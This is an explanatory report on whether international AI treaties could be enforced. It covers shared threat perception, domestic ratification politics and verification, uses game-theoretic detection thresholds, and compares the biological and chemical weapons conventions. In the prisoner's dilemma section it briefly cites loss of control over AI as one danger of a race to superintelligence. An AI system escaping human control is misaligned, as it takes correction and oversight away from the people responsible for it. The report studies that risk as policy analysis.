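# Whether International AI Treaties Can Be Enforced: Shared Threat Perception, Domestic Politics and Monitoring

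## How states enforce treaties without a world government

A treaty is a written agreement between states that binds them under international law. States have used treaties to limit warships and missiles, cut pollution and lower tariffs. Researchers now propose treaties on artificial intelligence (AI), with terms that range from sharing news of accidents to halting development of the most capable systems. No authority above states can force them to comply. International courts can hear disputes, but usually only if the states involved consent, and no police force enforces their rulings. An AI treaty would therefore last only as long as its parties believed they were better off complying with it.

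Three preconditions affect whether states would enforce an AI treaty. First, the parties need a shared threat perception, meaning they all believe that some outcome, such as an unchecked race to build ever stronger AI, would be bad for each of them, whoever causes it. Second, each government needs the domestic political capacity to ratify the treaty, make its own companies and agencies obey it, and keep it after a change of leaders. Third, the parties need verification, which means collecting and judging evidence on whether a party is complying, and it must work fast enough to leave time for a response. Speed matters because a party that appears to comply could rush to a forbidden capability before others can respond, which is known as breakout.

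A state complies with a treaty when it acts as it agreed to, whatever its reasons. Enforcement is anything that makes breaking the treaty worse for the state than keeping it. A state can comply without enforcement if it never wanted to do what the treaty forbids, and much of the scholarly debate about treaties is about how often this happens.

### From signature to breach

Signing a treaty usually commits a state to little until ratification, the domestic approval that makes the treaty binding. In the United States, this takes a two-thirds vote of the Senate. Chayes and Chayes (1993) note in *On Compliance* that presidents conclude many other international agreements without that vote, mostly with congressional authorization, and that international law counts these as treaties too. The process can be slow. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which sets out the general rules for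 treaties, dates from May 1969 but entered into force only in January 1980.

Once a treaty is in force, the Vienna Convention requires each party to perform it in good faith. Only states test nuclear weapons, so a government could comply with the 1963 ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water by restraining itself. A promise to cut sulfur dioxide is harder to keep because power stations and drivers produce the gas, so the government has to pass laws, write regulations and enforce them. An AI treaty would resemble the sulfur case, since private companies build most of the leading systems.

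Parties to a treaty watch each other for violations. They can use national technical means (their own satellites, sensors and intelligence) and, where the treaty allows, declarations and inspections. They rarely aim to detect every violation. When the US Congress demanded "adequate verification" of arms control agreements in 1977, Carter administration officials took this to mean identifying significant evasion in time to respond effectively.

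A party that finds a breach decides for itself what to do. It can complain, negotiate or take the matter to any body the treaty provides for. The Vienna Convention also lets it suspend the treaty, in whole or in part, after a material breach by the other side. US-Soviet arms agreements let either side withdraw at short notice if "extraordinary events" jeopardized its "supreme interests", so a state could leave lawfully even if neither side had cheated.

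### What an AI treaty might cover

Developers make an AI model through a training run, a long computation in which software adjusts the model's internal values to fit a body of data. Compute is the processing power that trains or runs AI models, and engineers count it in arithmetic operations (FLOP). *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) describes it as the chips, data centers and electricity that a developer uses. Superintelligence here means AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all mental tasks. Since September 2026, however, the US administration has used "super intelligence" for all AI.

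Under the mildest agreements, governments would alert one another to serious AI incidents, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a hotline in 1963. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) discusses common safety rules, which would go further without directly limiting capability. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers limits on the size of new training runs, which could slow or stop development. Gan examines a full pause, using "Plan A" from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, as the example. Under that plan, the United States and China would agree in 2029 not to race each other to superintelligence. They would halt work on more capable systems in 2035, once AI had reached the level of top human experts, and resume it in 2040. During the halt, inspectors would count chips and audit data centers.

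The draft in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is stricter still. It would also restrict research that contributes to frontier AI and limit chip exports to states outside the agreement. The paper proposes introducing these measures in stages, beginning with transparency, because the political will for the full version does not exist today.

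### What makes a breach expensive

Reciprocity is the simplest sanction. If one side stops complying, so does the other, and both lose what the treaty gave them. Retaliation adds a penalty from outside the treaty's terms, such as a tariff. *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) reports that between 1974 and 1994 the United States imposed or publicly threatened retaliation in half of the cases it took to the GATT, the trade regime that preceded the World Trade Organization (WTO).

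A breach also damages a state's reputation as a partner. Chayes and Chayes argue that without the 1972 treaty limiting missile defenses, a new Soviet system would have drawn a limited American countermove, but that building the same system in violation of the treaty would have provoked broad hostility and harmed cooperation for a long time.

Withholding benefits can work better than imposing fines, as it did with oil tankers. Until 1978 the rules limited how much oil a ship could discharge at sea, and discharges were at least several times the legal limit. Governments then required tankers to carry separate ballast tanks, and ports gained the power to turn away or detain a ship without the right certificate. A day's detention cost the operator about $20,000, far more than a typical fine, and compliance became almost perfect. Violations also became easier to detect, but Downs and colleagues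 doubt that this would have been enough without the detentions.

The remaining way to enforce a treaty is through domestic law. When a treaty becomes part of national law, a state's own courts can apply it, as courts in the European Union do with European law.

All of these methods depend on someone noticing the breach. In the standard theory of international institutions, as the political scientist Xinyuan Dai describes it, institutions supply information on compliance, and that information makes reciprocity and reputation effective. But information alone does not deter cheating. *Against racing to AGI* distinguishes verification, which shows a state what others are doing, from enforcement, which changes what a state can expect to gain by cheating.

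### Whether good compliance needs enforcement

Scholars disagree over how much enforcement machinery treaties need. Chayes and Chayes argue that no one can measure the overall rate of compliance, because there is no clear way to weigh Iraq's unbroken respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. Their working assumption is that states tend to comply, because states join treaties that suit them, officials follow rules by habit, and governments feel bound by their promises. On this view, deliberate cheating is uncommon, and most apparent breaches come from ambiguous wording, weak administrative capacity or the time that large economic changes take.

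It can be unclear whether a state has broken a treaty. World trade rules forbade import quotas, so US lawyers arranged for Japanese steelmakers to limit their sales "voluntarily", and it was debatable whether this broke the rules. Even rich states can lack the capacity to enforce rules within their borders. Iraq's nuclear program drew on suppliers in the United States and West Germany despite both governments' export controls.

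Chayes and Chayes consider sanctions costly, hard to organize and of doubtful effect. They do not expect perfect compliance with treaties, just as police on US interstates tolerate traffic that averages perhaps ten miles an hour over the limit. When the Soviet Union built a radar at Krasnoyarsk in breach of the missile-defense treaty, the United States protested for years but never seriously pursued withdrawal. The Soviet Union eventually admitted the breach and agreed to remove the radar.

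Downs and colleagues accept that compliance is high but reject the inference that enforcement is unnecessary. They imagine a school board member who wants to know whether budget cuts have harmed the district's orchestras. She counts mistakes at concerts, finds as few as in a better-funded district, and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. She has overlooked that orchestras with less practice choose easier pieces. States also choose which treaties to make, and they seldom spend years negotiating one that they expect to see broken. The same selection problem affects statistical studies of treaty effects. The important measure is the depth of cooperation, meaning how far a treaty makes states depart from what they would have done without it.

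In one example, two countries would each charge tariffs of 100% without a treaty. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5% survives if each violation brings two periods of punishment. Deeper cuts make cheating more tempting, so they require longer punishment. Even permanent punishment cannot support a cut of more than about 37%.

Trade history fits the argument. Under the GATT, either party to a dispute could veto a ruling. When governments agreed to deeper cuts in trade barriers in the 1990s, they also let the WTO authorize retaliation unless every member objects. Arms control fits less well, because the treaties at the end of the Cold War made deep cuts with few provisions for enforcement. Downs and colleagues answer that the Soviet political system behind the earlier arms race no longer existed. That is fair for the later treaties, but the treaty on intermediate-range missiles dates from 1987,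 four years before the Soviet Union dissolved.

The argument has different implications for different AI treaties. A pact on incident alerts would require little that governments had strong reasons to refuse. Its failures would probably resemble those Chayes and Chayes describe, such as late reports and disputes over what counts as an incident. A cap on frontier development would require a state to give up a large economic and military opportunity. Good compliance with shallow treaties is weak evidence that states would obey such a cap without enforcement.

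### Prisoner's dilemma or assurance game

How much policing a cap would need depends on whether a state would gain by cheating. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race. In an assurance game, sometimes called a trust dilemma, each side prefers restraint as long as the other holds back, and races only if it fears the other will. The numbers below illustrate the difference, showing the payoffs to one state in a single round.

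| Outcome for the state | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 3 | 3 |
| It races while the rival restrains | 5 | 2 |
| Both race | 1 | 1 |
| It restrains while the rival races | 0 | 0 |

*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race to superintelligence belongs in the right-hand column, because the dangers of racing, including loss of control over the AI, outweigh the prize. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) likewise holds that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium, and Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, call mutual restraint the rational choice for both powers. These conclusions depend on the table's value for racing alone, which a government will put nearer to 5 than to 2 if it thinks it could control the systems it builds. Governments may differ on this. According to *Superintelligence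 and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), only Washington so far appears to promote the idea of a race to superintelligence.

An assurance game does not remove the need for verification either. Suppose a state believes that its rival will hold back with probability q. With the payoffs in the table, restraint is worth 3q and racing is worth 2q + (1 − q), so restraint is better only if q is above one half. If the payoff for holding back alone were −4 instead of 0, because the rival would then dominate, q would have to exceed five sixths, or about 83%. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that shocks such as the Cuban missile crisis and the attacks of September 11 produced deep and fairly quick cooperation, even between rivals, but that states might still cooperate only if they can check on each other.

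### A repeated game

The harder case is the prisoner's dilemma. It ends in a race if states play it only once, but a treaty can hold over many rounds because a state that cheats today risks losing cooperation later.

In the left-hand column, a state receives 3 per round for mutual restraint, 1 for a mutual race and 5 for cheating undetected. The discount factor, d, is the weight a state gives to the next round relative to the present one, and p is the chance that the other side detects cheating in a given round. If cheating is detected, the treaty ends and both sides race from then on, a threat that game theorists call the grim strategy.

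A state that always complies receives 3 + 3d + 3d² and so on, which adds up to 3/(1 − d). A state that cheats once receives 5 now. From the next round it gets 1 per round if the other side caught it and 3 per round if not, for a total of

5 + d[p × 1 + (1 − p) × 3]/(1 − d).

Restraint pays if 3/(1 − d) is at least as large as this. Multiplying both sides by (1 − d) gives 3 ≥ 5(1 − d) + d(3 − 2p), which simplifies to

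p ≥ (1 − d)/d.

With d = 0.9, the threshold is 0.1/0.9, or about an 11% chance of detection per round. It is low because a state that cheats gains 2 points once but, if caught, loses 2 points in every later round. The threshold is the same for a state that plans to cheat in every round until it is caught.

Shared threat perception lowers the detection threshold. If both sides rate the mutual race at −1 instead of 1, and being left behind as worse still, a side caught cheating loses 4 points per round, and the threshold halves to (1 − d)/2d, or about 6%.

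Fragile domestic politics, by contrast, raises the threshold. Suppose the treaty has only an 80% chance of surviving each round, because a new government may abandon it or a legislature may refuse to fund it, and the race resumes if the treaty collapses. A state then has less to lose by cheating, since the treaty may collapse anyway. The effective discount factor is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and with the original payoffs the threshold rises to 0.28/0.72, or about 39%. With both the greater fear of a race and fragile politics, the threshold is about 19%.

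The model's most serious omission is the possibility that one side gains a decisive and irreversible lead. It assumes there is always another round in which to punish cheating. At a detection rate of 11% per round, a state that cheats still has roughly an even chance of going six rounds unnoticed. If six rounds were enough to build something its rival could never match, the threat to end the treaty would come too late, and an 11% detection rate would not be enough to deter cheating.

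In Gan's model, chips keep accumulating during a pause, so a secret program could reach the frozen frontier sooner with every month that passes. The time a follower would need to reach it falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 5.74 months after two years. Once it drops below 6.89 months, in month 18.9 of the pause, the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than cooperation is worth. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to month 31.8, and doubling it rules the agreement out from the start. These dates are illustrations rather than forecasts, because they rest on assumed payoffs and an assumed doubling of compute every six months. Even so, the five-year pause in Plan A is longer than the agreement lasts in any of these cases.

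The simple game also leaves out false alarms, which would lead to honest parties being punished and make a treaty less attractive to keep. And it assumes that a state would carry out its threat to restart the race. A government that dreads the race has reason to hesitate, and will restart it only if it fears falling behind even more. Shared fear of the race therefore makes the punishment heavier but may make the threat less believable.

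Finally, the game begins with a treaty already in place. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* points out that whether a deal can be enforced matters in practice only once both sides are seriously open to one.

### Two-level games

The 80% in the example stands in for what Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, calls a two-level game. A national leader bargains with foreign governments at one table (Level I) and with legislators, agencies, parties and interest groups at another (Level II). Putnam calls the set of international agreements that a domestic constituency would accept its win-set. A deal is possible only if the two countries' win-sets overlap.

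Putnam uses "ratification" to mean any domestic decision, formal or informal, that an agreement requires, and it is not limited to democracies. For example, the Japanese military had a special role in ratifying the London Naval Treaty of 1930. If labor unions refuse to cooperate with an austerity program that their government has negotiated abroad, ratification has in effect failed.

Putnam distinguishes voluntary defection, where a government breaks its word for its own gain, from involuntary defection, where it cannot deliver what it promised. Outsiders may struggle to tell them apart, and a government may pass off one as the other. They need different remedies, because better detection deters a government that is considering cheating but does little to help a president keep a promise that the Senate has voted down.

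Putnam's main example shows that international and domestic bargaining can also reinforce each other. At the Bonn summit of 1978, West Germany promised a fiscal stimulus worth 1% of its national product, Japan promised new efforts to reach 7% growth, and President Carter promised to decontrol domestic oil prices. The Germans and the Japanese enacted their parts more than six months before Carter acted on his. He could have accepted their concessions and done nothing in return, but he kept his promise, partly because breaking it would have done serious political and diplomatic damage. A minority inside each government also already wanted the promised policy, and used the foreign pressure to win the argument at home.

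A narrow win-set, meaning a small range of agreements that could be ratified at home, raises the risk of failure but can help in bargaining. During the Panama Canal negotiations, American officials resisted further concessions by warning that any treaty would have to satisfy 67 senators. It also matters who the leader is. *Hawks, Doves, and Arms Control* (2018) finds that dovish presidents face a credibility gap when they argue for arms reductions. They can close it by winning the endorsement of well-informed legislators, but they have to offer something in return.

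### The military cost of inspection

Making cheating easier to detect may require inspectors, who can learn more than whether a state is complying. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, consider this the main obstacle to arms control. A deal has to reveal enough for the monitoring state to catch cheating, but not so much that it tempts that state to attack or to arm against the weaknesses it has found. If deterring cheating requires more openness than the inspected state can safely allow, the two sides will make no deal, even though both would gain from one.

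Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which took years to build in open yards where spies and reporters could count them. They reached no agreement on armies or air forces. Civilian aircraft factories could switch to making bombers, so limits would have needed inspections. Britain feared that inspections would expose how low its military stocks had fallen.

Iraq had suspended its weapons programs by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors' visits to presidential palaces and to the office that handled both weapons concealment and Saddam Hussein's personal security. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq was hiding weapons.

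The naval case also shows how much a state can miss when it monitors from outside. Downs and colleagues cite two American carriers of nearly 36,000 tons, when the limit was 33,000, and a Japanese cruiser 20% over its announced size. Coe and Vaynman treat such excesses as marginal because no state could have hidden an extra battleship. With national technical means, states could count ships but not measure their tonnage, and a count was mostly enough for that treaty.

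AI looks more like aircraft than battleships because it is dual-use, meaning it has both civilian and dangerous uses. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes the dilemma this creates for states, which want to restrain military competition without giving up valuable civilian applications. The chips that train a forbidden model can also serve ordinary customers. An inspector with enough access to tell the difference might learn a company's research methods or what its military clients are doing.

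Coe and Vaynman suggest that a trusted third party could inspect a state and report only whether it was complying, and that better sensors could reduce the need for inspections. Inspections can also be limited in what they examine. For the 1987 missile treaty, American negotiators devised a sensor that could show whether a missile leaving a factory was of a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

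Their model also implies that if monitoring were perfect and revealed only whether each side was complying, a deal would be possible even where one side could arm quickly and the other could respond only slowly. The slower side would be no worse off than without a treaty. That may not be true of an AI pause, because a state that has let its own program lapse could take longer to respond than if it had never stopped.

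## The bans on biological and chemical weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) and the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) help to show what inspectors add to a ban. Each outlaws a whole class of weapons that states can make with dual-use equipment. A fermenter can grow anthrax or yogurt cultures, and a chemical plant can produce pesticides or the ingredients of nerve gas. Neither treaty could simply ban the equipment, so both let a state hold dangerous microbes or toxic chemicals only in types and quantities that a permitted purpose justifies. The treaties differ mainly in how anyone would discover a violation.

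| | Biological Weapons Convention | Chemical Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 1975 | 1997 |
| Reporting | Yearly exchange of information since 1987, not legally binding | Compulsory declarations of weapons and relevant civilian plants |
| Routine inspections | None | Yes |
| Short-notice inspections of suspected sites | None | Yes |
| Where a complaint goes | UN Security Council | The treaty's own governing bodies, then the Security Council |

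### The Soviet program and Sverdlovsk

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972. Many governments then saw little military use in biological weapons (Klotz, Chevrier and colleagues, 2000, *Implementing the Biological Weapons Convention Protocol in the United States*), and they accepted a ban that nobody could verify. The Soviet Union signed it and then expanded its secret program. From 1973 much of the work took place inside Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organization. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) puts Biopreparat's staff at more than 50,000 and reports that the organization stockpiled anthrax and smallpox, with some agents ready for use on intercontinental missiles.

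Ken Alibek, a deputy director of Biopreparat who defected in 1992, later wrote that he and his colleagues never believed the United States had given up its biological weapons program in 1969. Inspections might not have changed Soviet policy, but without them the United States had no good way to show that it had ended the program.

Beginning in April 1979, anthrax killed at least 68 people in Sverdlovsk, a city of 1.2 million people 1,400 kilometers east of Moscow. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. That October a Russian-language newspaper in Frankfurt reported a germ accident, and American analysts reviewed their satellite images and intercepted signals from the spring. According to *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001), they found that there had been roadblocks and decontamination trucks around a military site called Compound 19, and that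 the Soviet defense minister had visited the city. The United States accused the Soviet Union of violating the BWC.

The accusation was correct, but for more than a decade the United States could not prove it. The CIA asked Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had long campaigned against biological weapons, to review the evidence. He was skeptical, partly because most of it was second-hand. American intelligence agencies had also accused Soviet allies of spraying a toxin known as "yellow rain" in Southeast Asia, and the evidence did not support that charge. Other scientists pointed out that even if anthrax had leaked, it might have come from defensive research, which the treaty allows. In 1988 Soviet doctors presented autopsy data at American scientific meetings and described 96 cases, 79 of which they attributed to eating bad meat. Meselson told a Senate hearing the next year that the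 evidence favored the Soviet explanation.

The truth came out after a change of regime. Boris Yeltsin, who had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk in 1979, believed the KGB and the military had lied to him. In February 1992, as president of Russia, he told President George H. W. Bush that the American charges were right, and he repeated this in public in May. He also said that some of his own experts had done everything they could to keep the facts from him. Yeltsin wanted to comply and banned the program by decree, but he could not be sure that his military would comply too. In 1998 a senior general was still denying the accident.

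Yeltsin's government let Meselson's team into the city. The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, so *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) reconstructs the outbreak from gravestones, pathologists' notes, interviews with families and a list of the dead that the government had used to pay compensation. The team worked out where 66 of the victims had probably been during the day in the first week of April. Sixty were in a narrow strip running about four kilometers south from Compound 19. Five victims from elsewhere had attended army reserve classes inside the strip, starting on Monday, April 2. Between that morning and the first recorded illness, the wind blew along the strip only on that Monday. Livestock had died in six villages farther along the same line, one of them 50 kilometers away.

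This work identified the source and the day of the leak more than 13 years after it happened. Investigators with access in 1979 could have done the same, probably within weeks. Wampler and Blanton add that the immediate cause was a filter that maintenance workers had failed to replace.

After the accident, the Soviet authorities moved anthrax production to Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, where the plant could make an estimated 300 tons of spores in 220 days. Western governments had understated the problem in their earlier accusations, and learned the scale of the program from Alibek and an earlier defector, Vladimir Pasechnik. American officials first visited Stepnogorsk in 1995. The Soviet Union never faced a penalty under the treaty, whose only formal remedy was a complaint to the Security Council, where Moscow had a veto.

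### Why the inspection protocol failed

Britain, Russia and the United States first tried to settle their suspicions by visiting one another's sites. Russian officials kept the visitors out of the areas that interested them most, and the three governments had given up by 1996. On one of the return visits, in February 1994, a Russian team toured a Pfizer plant in Indiana. The State Department handled the visit badly, which left American drug companies warier of foreign inspectors for a long time.

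In 1994, the BWC's members set up a negotiating forum, the Ad Hoc Group, to write a binding inspection protocol. The group's Hungarian chairman, Tibor Tóth, eventually produced a draft. It consisted mainly of three measures, according to NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats. States would declare the facilities that were easiest to misuse and answer questions about them. Inspectors would visit randomly chosen sites to check the declarations, and would investigate specific allegations of cheating.

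Negotiators disagreed about how hard it should be to start such an investigation. *Strengthening the BWC* (Tucker, 1998) describes two proposals, a "red light" rule, under which an inspection goes ahead unless the governing council votes to stop it, and a "green light" rule, under which it goes ahead only if the council votes for it. The United States wanted a green light with a simple majority. The Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America (PhRMA), the trade association of the large American drug companies, wanted a three-quarters majority. Russia preferred to leave complaints with the Security Council.

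The Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Modest Progress* describes both the United States and Russia as ambivalent about verification from early in the talks. For the first three years, the US delegation had no agreed position. The National Security Council wanted intrusive inspections, while the departments of Defense, Energy and Commerce wanted to protect secret programs and business information. Senior officials broke the deadlock only in January 1998, when a confrontation with Iraq over its weapons made the American silence in Geneva look odd.

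Drug companies had reasons to worry about inspectors. Tucker reports that the DNA sequences in the engineered microbe that produces human insulin were worth an estimated more than $1 billion. A company's reputation could also suffer if a rival government accused it of making weapons. But the industry accepted some kinds of inspection. Klotz and colleagues included members of both PhRMA and the Federation of American Scientists, and both groups supported annual declarations and challenge investigations. They disagreed over visits to sites that nobody had accused of violations. The scientists thought these visits were essential, while the companies thought they would yield too little to justify the risk.

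On July 25, 2001, the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the Ad Hoc Group that the United States could not support the draft "even with changes". According to Whitehair and Brugger's *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection*, he argued that inspections would endanger company secrets and American biodefense work, yet would have almost no chance of exposing a guilty state, which could hide its program in facilities it had no duty to declare. No other country at the session opposed the draft. Elisa Harris, who had coordinated biological weapons policy in the Clinton White House, wrote that the Clinton administration would have embraced it. Some delegations wanted to go ahead without the United States, but according to NTI, Tóth saw no sense in a protocol that did not cover one of the world's largest biotechnology industries.

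The drug industry contributed to this result but probably did not decide it. Mahley denied that lobbying had settled the matter in *Mahley News Conference on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001), but he would have said so in any case. Better evidence is that PhRMA accepted declarations and challenge investigations, while the administration rejected the entire text. The Pentagon and the CIA also had secret biodefense projects to protect, and SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, cites American unwillingness to open such work to outsiders as an additional reason for the rejection. Industry had more influence earlier, when its demands for limits on inspectors' access helped weaken the draft that officials then rejected as too weak.

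Inspections may also have threatened trade secrets less than companies feared. Industry scientists and managers working with CSIS (2004), a Washington think tank, planned trial inspections to test whether monitors could check a plant without exposing its secrets.

In December 2001 the United States proposed ending the Ad Hoc Group's mandate. Members eventually agreed to hold annual meetings instead, and for the first time a BWC review conference issued no final declaration, according to the Arms Control Association. Wasil and colleagues count three full-time staff in the unit that supports the convention.

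A four-year working group on strengthening the BWC is due to deliver its recommendations at a review conference in 2027. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reports that the group had five negotiating days left after its August 2026 session. Delegations had made progress on a body to follow scientific developments but remained far apart on export controls, which had also divided rich and poor countries in the 1990s. Some want easier access to biological materials and equipment, while others want to keep the right to refuse exports. Verification is on the group's agenda, but even if the group agreed on a report, countries would still have to negotiate an inspection system.

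### How the chemical ban works

The CWC has an inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. Each member must declare any chemical weapons it has and the plants that made them, and destroy both while inspectors watch. It must also declare civilian plants that handle certain chemicals above set amounts. The treaty sorts these chemicals into three lists called schedules. Schedule 1 covers warfare agents, such as sarin, and their closest ingredients. Schedule 2 chemicals have limited commercial uses. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry uses in bulk, such as phosgene, which was used as a poison gas in the First World War and is now used to make plastics. A plant must report a Schedule 3 chemical if it makes more than 30 tonnes of it in a year, and a site that makes more than 200 tonnes is open to inspection.

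Routine inspections require no accusation. Inspectors visit a declared plant and compare it with the declaration. In the years before the Covid pandemic, they made about 240 such visits to industrial sites a year. The number depends on funding as well as law. SIPRI notes that a budget shortfall in 2001 forced the OPCW to cut inspections.

A challenge inspection, by contrast, begins with an accusation by another member and can go to any site, declared or not. The accused state may get only 12 hours' notice and has no right to refuse. The CWC uses the red-light rule, so the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop an inspection only with a three-quarters vote within 12 hours. Under "managed access", the host can protect secrets by locking up papers, turning off computers and draping equipment in cloth, but it must make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' concerns in another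 way. It can also delay the team's entry to the site for up to 108 hours after the team arrives in the country, which is enough time to empty a laboratory but not to dismantle a large plant.

In the Chemical Weapons Convention's first 25 years, no state requested a challenge inspection, although several publicly accused others of cheating. An accuser would have to reveal some of its intelligence and could expect a request to inspect its own sites in return. The inspection might also find nothing and so help to clear a guilty state. American law lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds, although the treaty does not allow this. Challenge inspections may still have deterred some cheating, but nobody has tested whether they would work against a state that resisted.

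The CWC also gives countries a reason to join by restricting chemical trade with non-members. Members may not trade Schedule 1 chemicals with non-members, and since 2000 they have been barred from trading Schedule 2 chemicals with them as well. Before exporting Schedule 3 chemicals to non-members, they must obtain an assurance that the buyer will use them only for permitted purposes.

### Industry and the Senate

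These trade limits gave American chemical companies a reason to want ratification, because their exports would face the limits if the United States stayed out. The Chemical Manufacturers Association estimated the possible loss at $600 million a year. But the industry's support began much earlier. In 1978 the US delegation invited the association to advise it, and over the following years industry representatives helped shape the rules on managed access and confidentiality. The association eventually pledged "unqualified support" for the treaty. Tucker considers this endorsement crucial in the Senate and contrasts the case with that of PhRMA, which the White House did not consult when it drew up its 1998 position on the biological protocol.

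Ratification was still difficult. The United States signed the CWC in January 1993, and in September 1996 the Clinton administration withdrew the treaty before a Senate vote it expected to lose. Jesse Helms, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, argued that the most dangerous states would cheat or never join. The administration accepted 28 conditions and agreed to a reorganization of the foreign policy agencies that Helms had long wanted. On April 24, 1997, five days before the treaty entered into force, the Senate approved it by 74 votes to 26, seven more than the required two-thirds.

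Approval came with conditions, including one that weakened inspections by barring inspectors from taking samples out of the United States for analysis. The United States was then slow to implement the treaty. In mid-1999 American officials told other members that they were unlikely to submit declarations on US industry that year. European governments protested because their countries were receiving close to 60% of industry inspections, according to the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament research group.

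### Destroyed stockpiles

Eight states declared 72,304 tonnes of chemical agents in total, and by July 2023 the OPCW had verified the destruction of all of it. Russia, which had declared about 40,000 tonnes, finished in 2017, and the United States finished last. Both missed the original deadline of 2007 and an extension to 2012. These delays fit Chayes and Chayes's view that many breaches reflect limited capacity, because destroying old nerve gas safely is slow and expensive.

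The total somewhat overstates what the treaty achieved. Congress had already ordered the army in 1985 to destroy most of the American stockpile, so part of what the United States did under the treaty was already its policy. The total also covers only the weapons that states chose to declare.

### Syria and Novichok

Syria joined the CWC in 2013, a few weeks after a sarin attack killed hundreds of people in the Damascus suburb of Ghouta and the United States threatened air strikes. Under a US-Russian plan it gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, most of which foreign ships carried away for destruction. The threat of force, together with pressure from its ally Russia, led Syria to give up the chemicals when the treaty alone had not.

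But Bashar al-Assad's government kept part of its arsenal and went on attacking its opponents with sarin and chlorine. OPCW investigators documented the attacks, and Russia used its veto to protect Syria in the Security Council. The United States bombed Syrian targets in 2017, and did so again with Britain and France in 2018. OPCW members suspended Syria's voting rights in April 2021, after it had been violating the treaty for years. Naharnet's *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026) notes that this was the first time they had punished a member in this way.

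As in Russia, fuller disclosure followed a change of regime. Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and the new authorities opened undeclared sites to inspectors. In May 2026 the OPCW announced the discovery of dozens of chemical bombs and rockets. Its Executive Council restored Syria's vote in July, citing a "significant change in circumstances", according to Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026). By September Syria had destroyed at least 42 aerial bombs, the first such destruction since 2014, according to Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026).

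Novichok agents, a family of nerve agents that Soviet chemists developed in secret, exposed a different weakness. In March 2018, less than six months after the OPCW confirmed that Russia had destroyed its declared weapons, attackers used one in Salisbury, England, against the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter. Both survived, but a British woman who came into contact with the poison later died. The OPCW confirmed Britain's identification of the substance, and Britain blamed Russian military intelligence. More than 20 countries expelled about 150 Russian officials, and the United States imposed sanctions. In 2019 the OPCW's members added Novichok agents to Schedule 1. In 2020 European laboratories found a Novichok agent in the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny, and more sanctions followed. Russia denied responsibility in both cases and kept its vote in the OPCW.

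The penalties did not visibly change Russian behavior. According to Wasil and colleagues, the United States later determined that Russian forces had used chemical weapons against Ukrainian troops. Russia lost its seat on the OPCW's Executive Council in an election and faced further American sanctions, but the OPCW judged the evidence it had received "insufficiently substantiated" and did not open an inspection.

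### Why only one ban has inspectors

Military usefulness explains some of the difference. In 1972, governments that expected little from germ weapons had little reason to pay for inspectors. Armies had used chemical weapons on a large scale in the First World War and again in the Iran-Iraq war of the 1980s, so states wanted to know who still had them. By 2001, however, the United States knew about Biopreparat and Iraq's germ-filled bombs, and it was already destroying its own chemical weapons. The biological protocol still failed that year, which suggests that fear of a weapon is not enough to produce inspections.

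Ease of detection fits the record better. As Tucker explains, a militarily useful stock of mustard gas or sarin runs to many tons and needs a large plant. A few kilograms of dried anthrax could be enough, and a 50-liter fermenter could produce them within weeks. Mahley made essentially this point when he objected that cheats would simply work elsewhere. The CWC's record also suggests that quantity matters more than whether a weapon is chemical or biological. Inspectors verified the destruction of tens of thousands of tonnes of chemical agent, but visits to factories were never likely to reveal the tiny amount of nerve agent that an assassin needs.

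Even so, Mahley's argument goes too far if it means that inspectors can never find a biological program. UN inspectors in Iraq audited import records and found that the government could not account for 17 tons of bacterial growth medium. The Security Council had imposed these inspections on a defeated country, and few states would voluntarily give inspectors such sweeping powers. But a program as large as Biopreparat, with tens of thousands of staff, would also have been much harder to hide than a single fermenter.

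Industry's position also mattered, and the government had partly shaped it. Makers of bulk chemicals had fewer secrets to lose than drug companies, had more to fear from staying outside the CWC, and had helped write its rules. PhRMA might have moved closer to supporting the protocol if officials had involved it in the same way, much as chemical producers changed their position on protecting the ozone layer. But the protocol never reached the Senate, where industry support had counted most for the CWC.

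The difficulty of detecting violations and industry's concern about trade secrets probably acted together, because officials who expected inspections to find very little had no reason to accept even a modest risk to trade secrets. Two treaties are too few to show how much each factor contributed. The change of president in 2001 may also have mattered, if Harris was right about what the Clinton administration would have done.

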